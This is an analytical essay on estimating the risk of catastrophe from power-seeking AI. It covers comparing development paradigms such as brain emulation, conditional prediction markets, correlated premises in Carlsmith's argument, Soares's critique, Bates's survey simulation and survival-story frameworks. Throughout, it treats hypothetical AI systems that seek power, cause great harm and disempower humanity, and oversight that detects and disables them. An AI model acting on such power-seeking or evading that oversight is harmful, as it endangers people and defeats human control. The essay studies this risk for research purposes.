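After one paradigm produces the first APS systems, another may produce them too. Carlsmith's harm premise is about what some deployed APS systems do, whoever built them. So the risk if B comes first has to include the risk from any A systems that somebody builds later.

A company might build a system that answers scientific questions without making plans of its own (paradigm B). The system might pose very little danger, but a competitor could still train an agent (paradigm A), and might find it easier with the first system's help. Suppose that B's own systems carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, and that if they cause none, there is a 50% chance that a rival builds A, which carries an 8% risk. The total risk is about 5%, and four-fifths of it comes from A. Making B's systems perfectly safe would reduce the total by only about one percentage point.

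The first paradigm might also make later ones safer. If B's systems helped researchers test and monitor A, halving A's risk to 4%, the total in this example would fall to about 3%. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon described emulation as "not a stable resting point" but said it may help people build safe AI. On this view, much of emulation's value depends on how people use the time before other systems arrive.

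Emulations might not stay as they were at the start. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman points out that emulations could be cheap to copy and argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A risk estimate based on how one trustworthy person behaves would miss the dangers of such a group.

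Choosing a paradigm for the first system is therefore different from choosing one for all systems. A single company can choose B for itself, but keeping everyone else from building A would take something like an enforced international agreement. An estimate of the risk if the company chooses B must include the risk from its rivals, and an estimate of the risk under an agreement must include the chance that somebody breaks it.

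### Research that helps another paradigm

Work on one paradigm can speed up another. The standard example is brain emulation, which would require detailed brain scans and a much better understanding of how neurons compute. Researchers would probably learn to imitate parts of the brain long before they could emulate a whole person. AI developers could use those partial results to build brain-inspired systems that have some of the brain's abilities without a particular person's values.

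Machine learning could make the problem worse. If researchers can't measure some property of neurons, they might train a model to estimate it. Training for useful performance is easier than training for close resemblance to a human, so the result may be more capable but less like the person whose brain they scanned.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 8% if we chose ordinary AI, 3% if we chose emulation and 12% if we chose brain-inspired AI. A programme to develop emulation makes emulation two percentage points more likely to come first and brain-inspired AI three points more likely, both at the expense of ordinary AI. The shift to emulation lowers the overall risk by 0.10 percentage points, but the shift to brain-inspired AI raises it by 0.12. The programme therefore increases the overall risk by 0.02 points, even though emulation is the safest of the three.

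The argument depends on how many partial results would reach AI developers and whether they could use them. A well-contained project might leak little. Research that maps the connections between neurons without working out how the brain learns might help AI developers less. If they had already discovered the brain's most useful principles, further work on emulation would teach them less. The example's result would change sign if the programme raised the chance of brain-inspired AI by two points instead of three.

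### What a small amount of effort achieves

Most decisions don't settle which paradigm comes first. A grant might make B slightly more likely, and its benefit is the change in probability multiplied by the difference in risk between choosing A and choosing B. In the arrival-date example, a grant that moved one percentage point of probability from A to B, whether APS systems arrived early or late, would reduce the overall risk by 0.04 percentage points. If the grant worked only when APS systems arrived early, each percentage point moved in those cases would reduce the risk in them by 0.06 points. If it worked only when they arrived late, the equivalent reduction would be 0.02 points.

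Such a grant may be a poor use of money even if B is much safer. In the example, overall risk is 6.6%, and 5.2 points of that come from cases in which A arises. Research that reduced A's risk by just a hundredth would lower overall risk by 0.05 points, slightly more than the grant for B would. In early debates about brain emulation, some people thought it would probably be safer if emulations came first but doubted that speeding them up was the best use of money.

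The two kinds of work may also differ in how much of each would happen without the grant. Neuroscientists already do some of the research that emulation would need, whereas few people may be working on a particular safety problem. Researchers might also need decades to develop a theory of safe AI, or governments might need decades to build institutions that could regulate emulations. If so, the funder has to consider which work will be hardest to do later, and comparing finished paradigms doesn't answer that.

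### Conditional prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, so we can read a price of 12 cents as a 12% probability. A conditional market refunds the bets unless some other event also happens, so its price estimates a conditional probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, which he called futarchy. For AI paradigms, this could mean running one market on catastrophe if A arises and another on catastrophe if B does, then choosing the paradigm with the lower price.

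*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which this kind of reasoning fails. Of seven equally likely states of the world, Hillary Clinton wins the American presidential election in three and Jeb Bush wins in four. North Korea launches a nuclear attack in one state of each group. The attack depends on whether the country's leader stays in power, not on who wins the election. If voters forced either candidate to win, the chance of an attack would be 2/7. But a market would price the attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins, because Clinton's victory is more common in states where the leader stays in power. Someone who acted on these prices would prefer Bush, even though electing him would not lower the chance of an attack.

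One suggested remedy is to commit in advance to letting the market decide. Dynomight (2025), in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, argues that this isn't enough. Suppose people can bet on two coins landing heads, and only the coin with the higher final price gets flipped. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader should want A flipped, but B is the better bet. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, the bet goes ahead and she wins.

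In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices can mislead in this way. He quotes Dynomight's account of an experiment by Bolton Bailey, in which traders bid B far above A before they learned what kind of coin B was. The organisers then revealed this, and the prices were sound by the time the market closed. Hanson says the bias arises only if new information appears after traders set the price and before somebody decides. He would avoid it by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision time clearly. If the right time to decide is uncertain, he would hold a market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

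*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) replies that traders can create a confounder even when the market decides. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in New York, which would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that the market will approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of prosperity. They will then pay more for contracts conditional on approval, and the market may approve the bull. This depends on traders sharing that belief. They could equally treat approval as a sign of desperation and pay less for those contracts.

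Choosing at random would break the link between the choice and its circumstances. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market on whether scientific findings will hold up, in which each study might have a flat 5% chance of being picked for a new replication attempt. Bets on the studies picked pay 20 times as much, to compensate for the low chance that they count. This works for studies because picking one at random does little harm. But random rules sometimes require the decision maker to take an action that traders expect to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, and few people would accept choosing at random how to build dangerous AI.

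In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests a less demanding version, in which the decision maker randomly rejects about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. He says this should give good estimates for rejection but might leave those for acceptance biased. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers settling 5% of decisions with a coin flip, and calculates that this would weaken the link between approval and economic conditions by only 5%.

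Hanson's remedies might work for a board deciding on a particular day whether to dismiss a chief executive. But an AI paradigm usually arises from many companies' decisions over several years, while new information about its dangers keeps appearing, so there is no single moment at which to read the prices. Even if Hanson is right about well-designed decision markets, the price of a contract on catastrophe given A is therefore better treated as a forecast than as an estimate of what choosing A would do. It may not even be a good forecast, since traders have little reason to bet on a catastrophe that would prevent them from collecting their winnings.

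Some people try to infer conditional probabilities from ordinary markets instead. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) looks at how the Democrats' chance of winning an election moved with the chance that their candidate, Platner, would drop out. It infers that he lowered their chance of winning by about 10 percentage points compared with an unknown replacement. This assumes, as the post acknowledges, that the news affected their prospects mainly by changing the chance that he would leave. The same inference would be weaker for AI, because news of a breakthrough in A makes A more likely to come first but also makes early arrival more likely, and both would affect a forecast of catastrophe.

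### Which comparison to use

A forecaster should use the risks given that each paradigm arose. In the arrival-date example, these are 10.4% for A and 2.8% for B. Each paradigm has a 50% chance of arising, so the weighted average is 6.6%, which equals the overall risk. The risks from choosing each paradigm average 6%, so they would fail the check against an overall estimate. If the forecaster also knows the arrival date, she should use the matching row of the table.

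A funder needs to know how a grant would change the probability of each paradigm, including any it would help by accident. The funder can then multiply each change by the risk of catastrophe if that paradigm were chosen, and adjust the result if the grant would also make the systems arrive sooner or make one paradigm safer.

A regulator should compare the world with a proposed rule to the world without it. If a rule made B certain to come first and changed nothing else, the overall risk in the example would fall from 6.6% to 4%. The reduction is 2.6 points rather than 4 because B would have come first half the time anyway. Most of the benefit comes when APS systems arrive early, since the risk then falls from 10.8% to 6%, compared with a fall from 2.4% to 2% when they arrive late. A regulator who used the observed figures would wrongly expect the rule to lower the overall risk to 2.8%. Even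 4% would be too low if developers outside the regulator's reach went on to build A.

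## How correlated premises change the estimate

A common objection to premise chains is that the premises are correlated, so multiplying their probabilities must give the wrong answer. "Correlated" can mean several things here. One premise may make another more or less likely. The estimator may be unsure of a fact that affects several premises at once, such as how competently governments will respond. Or the paradigm may raise or lower the probabilities of several premises together.

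### Premises that depend on each other

The chain rule already allows for dependence between premises. The product goes wrong only if the estimator assigns a premise a probability without assuming that the earlier premises are true.

It is easy to forget the earlier premises when estimating the probability of Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. By that point in the chain, safe systems have proved much harder to build than dangerous ones, somebody has deployed dangerous ones, and they have done perhaps a trillion dollars of damage. An estimator who instead asks how likely AI in general is to disempower humanity will probably choose too low a figure. But the earlier premises don't only raise the probability. Damage on that scale would be evidence that the systems were powerful and that precautions had failed, but it would also alarm governments, which could lower the probability.

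The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a rule of thumb for a similar problem. If an accident requires three human errors, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, multiplying the chances gives 1 in a billion. But an operator who falls ill might make all three errors. The NRC therefore suggests a minimum of 1 in 100,000 for the combined probability of the human errors in an accident sequence. Analysts who want to dismiss a sequence using a lower figure must first study in detail how the errors depend on each other.

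### Shared uncertainty in nuclear risk analysis

Premises can be correlated in an estimator's mind even if neither affects the other. Suppose a reactor has two identical pumps, and an accident happens only if both fail. Engineers don't know whether this type of pump fails on 0.1% or 1% of occasions, and think the two rates are equally likely. Whichever rate is right, one pump's failure has no effect on the other.

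The average failure rate is 0.55%, and multiplying it by itself gives about 0.0030%. But the chance that both pumps fail is 0.0001% at the lower rate and 0.01% at the higher one, which average about 0.0051%. Multiplying the averages therefore misses two-fifths of the risk. The general formula is

average of XY = (average of X) × (average of Y) + Cov(X, Y),

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

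The NRC calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and says it matters when analysts use the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more events. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, notes that NRC guidance has also called it epistemic correlation. The NRC compares average risks with its safety limits, so leaving out the correlation could make an unacceptable plant look acceptable. Analysts must include it or show that it is negligible.

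Running more simulations doesn't by itself account for correlation between premises. Deng (2018) observes that if analysts ignore the correlation, a single calculation with average inputs gives about the same mean risk as random sampling. The two methods can therefore agree because both omit the correlation.

The chain rule also gives the right answer here if the engineers treat the first pump's failure as evidence. That failure makes the higher failure rate more likely, so the chance that the second pump fails rises from 0.55% to about 0.92%. Multiplying 0.55% by 0.92% gives the correct 0.0051%. Probabilities that already include this update need no further correction for correlation, which would count the same evidence twice.

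AI risk estimators have no comparable failure records, but they often base several premises on one belief. For example, someone who is unsure how competent governments are will be unsure both whether governments would prevent the first great harm and whether they would stop it from growing. If the harm happens, she has some evidence that governments are less competent than she hoped.

### When the paradigm is the common cause

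The uncertain fact may be which paradigm produces the first APS systems. Suppose two paradigms are equally likely to do so, and a catastrophe requires two premises to be true. Under one paradigm, each premise has a 90% probability, and under the other, each has a 10% probability. Once we know the paradigm, learning whether one premise is true doesn't change the probability of the other.

The risk is 81% under the dangerous paradigm and 1% under the safe one, so the overall risk is 41% if the two paradigms are equally likely. Multiplying the average probabilities of the two premises, which are 50% each, gives only 25%.

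An estimator who follows the chain rule also gets 41%. If the first premise is true, the chance that we are dealing with the dangerous paradigm rises from 50% to 90%. The probability of the second premise is then 90% of 90% plus 10% of 10%, or 82%. Multiplying that by the first premise's 50% probability gives 41%.

The error grows with the number of premises. With six premises of this kind, the correct probabilities are 50%, 82%, 89% and then about 90% for each of the last three. They level off because by the third premise the estimator is almost sure which paradigm she is dealing with. The correct probabilities multiply to 26.6%, whereas six probabilities of 50% multiply to 1.6%.

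A common cause can also make the product of the averages too high. Suppose one paradigm's systems are so useful that the incentives premise is 90% likely, but so easy to inspect that the alignment premise is only 10% likely, and these figures are reversed for the other paradigm. The averages are still 50% each, so multiplying them gives 25%, but the chance that both premises hold is 9% under either paradigm.

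If an estimator knows only the two averages and not how the premises are related, the chance that both hold could be anywhere from zero to 50%. Tucker, Ginzburg, Oberkampf and colleagues review ways to calculate such bounds for risk assessments where analysts know little about how the inputs depend on each other. The range here is so wide that the estimator needs some view about what links the premises.

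A paradigm-specific chain avoids the problem because it assumes one paradigm throughout, so it doesn't average probabilities across paradigms. Separate chains give 81% for one paradigm and 1% for the other. The problem returns if the estimator checks these figures against an overall estimate that she got by multiplying averages. She would then expect the two risks to average 25% and might wrongly lower the 81%. A single chain can also have this problem if its paradigm is broad. For example, "present methods" might include both systems that plan far ahead and systems that don't, and several premises could depend on which of them developers build.

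### Soares and Carlsmith on hidden causes

The premises still share other causes after the estimator has fixed the paradigm. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. He objects that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. He also argues that if the first one or two surprising stages have come true, some underlying force probably drives all of them, which makes the later stages much more likely.

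Soares adds that the future often takes a course nobody described. If the first stages of a predicted sequence do happen, the reasoning behind the prediction was probably sound. An estimator should therefore be more confident in the remaining stages, even if the earlier ones don't cause them.

Carlsmith agrees with this last point but thinks a well-built argument should make the underlying force a premise. His example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely he was to be one, and then how likely he was to win if he was. The forecaster should also allow for the chance that he would win even if he wasn't.

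He also points out that some predictions do require many separate things to happen. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should multiply small, nearly independent probabilities. But he adds that if you did win the lottery as predicted, you should suspect that the person has some strange foresight.

Carlsmith suggests three possible common causes for the AI premises. AI might improve very quickly or in only a few hands, civilisation might be generally incompetent, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute and is very pessimistic about AI, might be right about most of the subject. Carlsmith doesn't see why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds, so he thinks a cause like Yudkowsky being right is the best candidate for linking them. If several of Yudkowsky's disputed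 claims came true, an estimator would have reason to trust the others more.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how many separate ways things could go well. Carlsmith thinks alignment might be easy, progress might be gradual, institutions might cope, or the usual way of thinking about AI agents might be confused. He gives each possibility more weight than Soares does, and together they lower his estimate of the risk considerably. They lower it less if they all depend on the same underlying fact, because if one proved false, the others would be more likely to be false too.

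An invented example shows what happens when an estimator states a common cause of the premises explicitly. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI progress will be sudden. The figures below are chosen so that each premise's average probability equals Carlsmith's figure.

| Premise | Sudden progress | Gradual progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment | 70% | 30% | 40% |
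| Harm | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 30% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Product of the column | 29.8% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

The true risk, assuming that APS systems are feasible, is 25% of 29.8% plus 75% of 4.1%, or 10.5%. Multiplying the averages gives 7.9%, about a quarter less. But adding "progress is sudden" as another required premise would give only 7.4%, because it leaves out the 3.1 points of risk from gradual progress. This is why Carlsmith wants the forecaster to include the cases in which Trump wins without being a good campaigner.

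An estimator who had updated properly would have put harm at 69% and disempowerment at 50%, because each earlier premise makes sudden progress more likely. She would have reached 10.5% without mentioning sudden progress. We can't tell whether Carlsmith's 65% and 40% already include this adjustment, since he might have raised them from lower figures.

Soares doubts that many AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, since their abilities might pass through that range very quickly. Carlsmith sympathised, and said he had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer correlation between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment.

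How much this would raise the risk depends on what happens in the cases that no longer stop at trillion-dollar damage. On Carlsmith's figures, if the first three premises hold, there is a 26% chance of harm that leads to disempowerment and a 39% chance of harm that stops short of it. Suppose he halved the 39%. If the removed cases became disempowerment, the probability of disempowerment given harm would rise from 40% to 70%, and the overall risk by 2070 from 5.1% to 9.0%. If they became cases without great harm, the probability of harm would fall from 65% to 45.5% and the probability of disempowerment given harm would rise to 57%, but the overall risk would stay at 5.1%. Soares has the first possibility in mind, because he expects the world to get no warning before the catastrophe.

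### Simulating the range of possible risks

Carlsmith got a risk of about 40% when he used high-end guesses for every premise, and 1% or less when he used low-end guesses. Both calculations move all the premises in the same direction at once. He notes that drawing the premises' probabilities from distributions narrows the range somewhat but misses some of the correlations.

The example with two paradigms shows why the range narrows. If the two premises are always either both 90% or both 10%, the risk is either 81% or 1%. If a simulation draws them separately, half of its results combine a 90% with a 10% and give a risk of 9%. The simulation has fewer extreme results, and its average falls from 41% to 25%.

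*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) reports a larger simulation of this kind. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions assumed that somebody had already invented AGI, and they set no end date. They covered Carlsmith's last five premises, with some rewording, and added the premise that nobody would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. The combined answers ranged from 57% for disempowerment to 97% for incentives, and their product was 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall risk directly, the combined answer was 23.2%.

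Bates then borrowed a method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why we see no alien civilisations when many estimates imply there should be plenty. To simulate each of 5,000 chains, Bates picked one respondent's answer to each of the six questions at random and multiplied the answers. The incentives figure in a chain might therefore come from one person and the alignment figure from another.

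About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates gave 1.6% as the best estimate and argued that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. The results lean towards low risk because a single low answer can make the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it. Even with a sixth answer of 100%, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to only about 1.3%.

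Several checks gave a similar pattern. When the simulation used only the self-described experts' estimates, or adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, 35% to 40% of the simulated risks were below 3%. Merging some premises, so that four remained, made extremely low risks rarer but hardly changed the 1.6% figure. When Bates varied Carlsmith's own figures by no more than 1%, the results stayed close to Carlsmith's original product. This suggests that the low results come from wide disagreement about the premises rather than a mistake in the calculation.

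The method's main weakness is that it draws each answer separately. Bates called it "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and gave brain emulation as an example. If emulation proved to be the best route to AGI, it might also make alignment easy, because the systems would copy human values. The alignment figure in the simulation would then need to depend on how AGI arrived. Bates thought this was fixable but said it would take a better statistician.

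The simulation mixes answers from different respondents, which is a serious limitation when comparing paradigms. One respondent may have been thinking of emulation when answering the alignment question, and another of language models when answering the disempowerment question. Multiplying their answers gives the risk for a future that neither of them expects. Mixing respondents also removes any tendency for people who find one premise likely to find the others likely too. If that tendency reflects real links between the premises, the average risk is higher than the simulation suggests.

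Critics also object that the 1.6% is a geometric mean, which very low risks pull down sharply. To calculate it, one converts each risk into odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root for n risks, and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world with a 1% risk and one with a 19% risk. The chance of catastrophe is 10%, the ordinary average, but the geometric mean is only 4.6%, and an insurer who charged for a 4.6% risk would lose money in the long run.

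Bates's results show how large this effect is. If 5% of the simulated risks are at least 50%, those cases alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the ordinary average, which puts it above 1.6%. The ordinary average of all the simulated risks is about 9.7%. Multiplying the ordinary averages of the answers to the six questions gives the same figure, because each question's answer is drawn independently, so the average of the products equals the product of the averages. The earlier 18.7% is higher because Bates combined the answers to each question using geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers near 100% as well as near zero.

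Using the median, the middle result, would not solve the problem. The median in Bates's simulation was a little under 3%, and it would stay the same if every risk in the top half doubled, even though the chance of catastrophe would then be much higher.

Bates accepts that the ordinary average and the median are both higher than 1.6%, but says that the spread matters more than any single figure. The best plan for a 1% risk and the best plan for a 19% risk may both differ from the best plan for their average, 10%. Bates therefore recommends spending more to find out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. This is a good reason to look at the spread, but someone who has to act before finding out still needs the ordinary average. If the premises are correlated, separate draws get the spread wrong too.

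### How correlation affects a comparison

Correlation between the premises can change a comparison if it is stronger under one paradigm than another. In the earlier worked example, A's risk was 7.9% and B's was 2.85%. Allowing for sudden progress raised A's risk by a third, to 10.5%. If it also raises B's by a third, to 3.8%, the ratio of A's risk to B's remains 2.77 and the difference grows from 5.05 to 6.7 percentage points. If sudden progress doesn't affect B's risk, the ratio rises to 3.7 and the difference to 7.7 points.

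An error in a probability that both paradigms share, such as disempowerment, also makes both estimates wrong in the same direction. The error cancels in the ratio, as the worked example showed, but only partly in the difference. If the disempowerment probability should be 50% lower, A's risk is 3.95%, B's is 1.4%, and the difference is 2.5 percentage points. If it should be 50% higher, A's risk is 11.9%, B's is 4.3%, and the difference is 7.6 points.

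The variance, a standard measure of spread, shows how much of the error cancels:

Var(R(A) − R(B)) = Var(R(A)) + Var(R(B)) − 2 Cov(R(A), R(B)).

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is roughly the typical distance from the average. In this example, it is 3.95 points for A and 1.43 points for B. The table shows the standard deviation of the difference for several levels of correlation, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always rise and fall together.

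| Correlation between the two errors | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| 0.9 | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 2.5 points |

The average difference is 5.05 points in every row because this kind of correlation changes only how uncertain the difference is. Some uncertainty remains even in the last row, because the same proportional error moves A's larger risk by more points than the other risk, and so changes the difference between them.

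The same formula applies to the ratio if the risks are replaced by their logarithms. Carlsmith's estimate varies tenfold from day to day. If each change multiplied the risks of two paradigms by the same factor, their ratio would stay constant, but the difference between them would be ten times as large on his most pessimistic day as on his most optimistic one.

Real errors may not be proportional. Suppose the estimator should have doubled the odds of the harm premise under both paradigms. A's 65% becomes 79%, and B's 50% becomes 67%. A's figure rises by a smaller factor because it was already closer to 100%, so the overall ratio falls from 2.77 to 2.52. Errors that affect only one paradigm don't cancel at all. If B is safer mainly because engineers can inspect its objectives, a mistake about how well inspection works will change B's risk but not A's.

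A simulation should therefore draw each shared fact once and use it for both paradigms. Suppose sudden progress is equally likely under A and B. A's risk is 29.8% and B's is 10.7% if progress is sudden, and 4.1% and 1.5% if it is gradual. A is nearly three times as dangerous in both cases. But if the simulation draws the speed of progress separately for each paradigm, almost one draw in five will compare A with gradual progress to B with sudden progress, making B seem more than twice as dangerous as A. Just as many will compare A with sudden progress to B with gradual progress, making A seem about 20 times as dangerous as B.

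An estimator can check for the same pattern in her own judgements by estimating both risks on several different days, without looking at her earlier answers, and seeing whether the estimates rise and fall together. This would capture the effects of her mood and recent reading, but not of mistakes she makes every time.

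## Whether the number and direction of the premises decide the answer

An estimator who allows properly for correlation can still get a misleading result because of how many premises she lists, or whether the list ends in catastrophe or survival. Neither choice would matter if her probabilities were consistent, since the chain rule gives the same answer for any correct division of the question, but people's probabilities may not be that consistent.

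### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for an argument that lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small answer. The standard example is Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of the Republican nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the website Arbital, objects that anyone can make almost any claim look unlikely this way, including claims that turn out to be true.

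One part of Yudkowsky's three-part diagnosis is that people update too little. Even estimators who know that each probability must assume the earlier stages have happened find it hard to update as much from imagining those stages as they would from seeing them happen.

People also miss routes to catastrophe that don't satisfy all the premises, so multiplying the premises' probabilities leaves out the risk from those routes. Carlsmith told Soares that he doubted such routes made up as much as half of the risk of a power-seeking catastrophe. Soares thought the most likely one was that someone would release a dangerous system by accident, even though it didn't look attractive to deploy.

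The third part is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the product. Suppose the right probability for a premise is 40%, and the estimator splits it into equally likely parts. Two parts need 63% each, four need about 80%, and ten need 91%. If she won't go above 80%, her ten parts multiply to at most 11% instead of 40%. Arbital suggests that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned to distrust figures like 90%. A sceptic who wants a low answer will also be tempted to list more stages.

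Yudkowsky's reasons don't fully justify calling the method "doomed" and recommending that nobody use it. An estimator who knows about the three mistakes can look for them in her list of premises or her probabilities, though she will find it harder to tell whether she has corrected them enough.

### Six premises or three

Soares suspects that Carlsmith's estimate mostly reflects this fallacy. If estimators try to look reasonably uncertain by keeping every probability near 50%, six premises give about 1 in 64 (1.5%) and three give about 1 in 8 (12.5%). Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, close to their geometric mean.

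But hedging can't explain much of Carlsmith's estimate if it moved the probabilities of all his premises the same fraction of the way to 50%. He gave two premises 40%, and hedging would have raised those figures. His 95% for the catastrophe premise also limits how much he can have hedged. Even if he privately thought that premise was certain, he moved it only a tenth of the way to 50%. Undoing the same proportional shift in all six premises raises the risk from 5.1% to 5.6%.

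He may have hedged some premises more than others, or updated too little on the earlier ones. But Soares would put the alignment premise at 90% instead of 40%, and a gap that large looks more like a disagreement about alignment than a difference in how confident they are willing to sound.

Carlsmith had anticipated the worry about the number of premises, and his report includes a three-premise version that keeps feasibility, drops incentives, and combines harm, disempowerment and catastrophe into a single claim. The table compares his figures with Soares's for the same premises.

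| Premise in the short chain | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Alignment | 35% | 95% |
| Disempowerment that is an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% |
| Product of the six-premise chain | 5.1% | 69% |

Carlsmith lowered the probability of the alignment premise from 40% to 35% because the short chain doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them dangerous systems are less likely to be tempting to deploy. The short chain should still give at least as high a risk as the long one, since any catastrophe that meets the long chain's six conditions also meets the short chain's three. Carlsmith's short chain gives a slightly lower risk, but the difference is no larger than we would expect from rounding.

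Carlsmith deliberately kept the figures in his two chains consistent, so their close match isn't independent evidence that the number of premises made no difference. He also said he was too used to the six premises for the exercise to remove much bias. A better check would be to ask for the short chain first, or to ask someone who had never seen the long one.

Soares did almost exactly that to himself. After giving the short chain 77%, he guessed that the long one would give a lower number, then quickly chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the fallacy either, and thought his real estimate should be above 77%.

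Part of the drop may come from rounding, because he chose his figures to the nearest 5%. In the short chain, he uses a single 95% for everything from deployment to catastrophe. In the long chain, he gives harm and disempowerment 95% each, which multiply to about 90%. To keep the product at 95%, he would have needed about 97.5% for each, which isn't a multiple of 5%. The effect is small here, but it would grow if he added more premises and kept rounding.

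### Chains that end in survival

Carlsmith also restated his argument with premises for avoiding catastrophe. In the three-premise version, people avoid catastrophe if APS systems don't become feasible (35%), if they do but safe ones aren't much harder to build (65%), or if safe ones are much harder to build but the dangerous systems don't cause an existential catastrophe (80%). The chance that at least one of these holds is about 95%, and a six-premise version gives the same result. He wanted to offset the tendency to think that a sceptic should give any claim a low probability.

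Soares replied that this doesn't address his objection. Catastrophe requires all of Carlsmith's negative claims to be true, whereas any one of his positive claims is enough for survival. If someone gives each positive claim 50%, the probability of survival is 7/8 with three claims and 63/64 with six. The probability of catastrophe is then 1/8 or 1/64, the same as with the negative claims, so catastrophe still looks unlikely.

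As a test, Soares listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive until 2070. People must have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment must be fairly easy, and AI researchers must take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone who wanted to seem suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He argued that hedging on this list makes catastrophe look likely, so an estimator should try both kinds of list and then reconcile them.

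Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that humanity might survive without all three requirements. For instance, even a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If the chance of survival with at least one requirement missing is 50%, the overall chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 61%. The chance with a requirement missing would have to be about 94% for the overall chance to reach the 95% that Carlsmith's own chain implies. Someone who accepts both the three figures and Carlsmith's estimate must therefore believe that the supposed requirements hardly matter.

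This lets the two sides argue about more specific questions, such as how well things would go if APS systems arrived in ten years or if alignment proved hard, rather than whether 5% sounds too low.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related complaint. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about how to reach a position from which they will probably win. He thought people considering AI should likewise ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith's premises describe only how a catastrophe could happen, and Lifland thought this led readers to picture one dangerous system or group of systems and forget how many developers might eventually be able to build one.

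Suppose that 20 developers each have a 97% chance of never releasing a system that could disempower humanity, and that their chances are independent. Someone who thinks only about a typical developer sees a 3% risk of release, but the chance that all 20 never release such a system is only 54%. In reality, developers share methods and regulators, so their outcomes would be correlated and the chance that none of them releases one would probably be higher.

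Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future would raise many other questions, such as whether people would misuse safe AI. He agreed that avoiding catastrophe requires a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and that his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland's suggestion can likewise be limited to asking what would make such a state stable, without deciding whether the rest of the future would go well.

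### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, builds its argument from four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four safeguards fail, so the risk is the product of their four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed.

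Several imaginary estimators serve as examples. The middle columns of the table show the chance that each safeguard succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| Estimator | Scientific barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
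| Ban fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The risks aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction.

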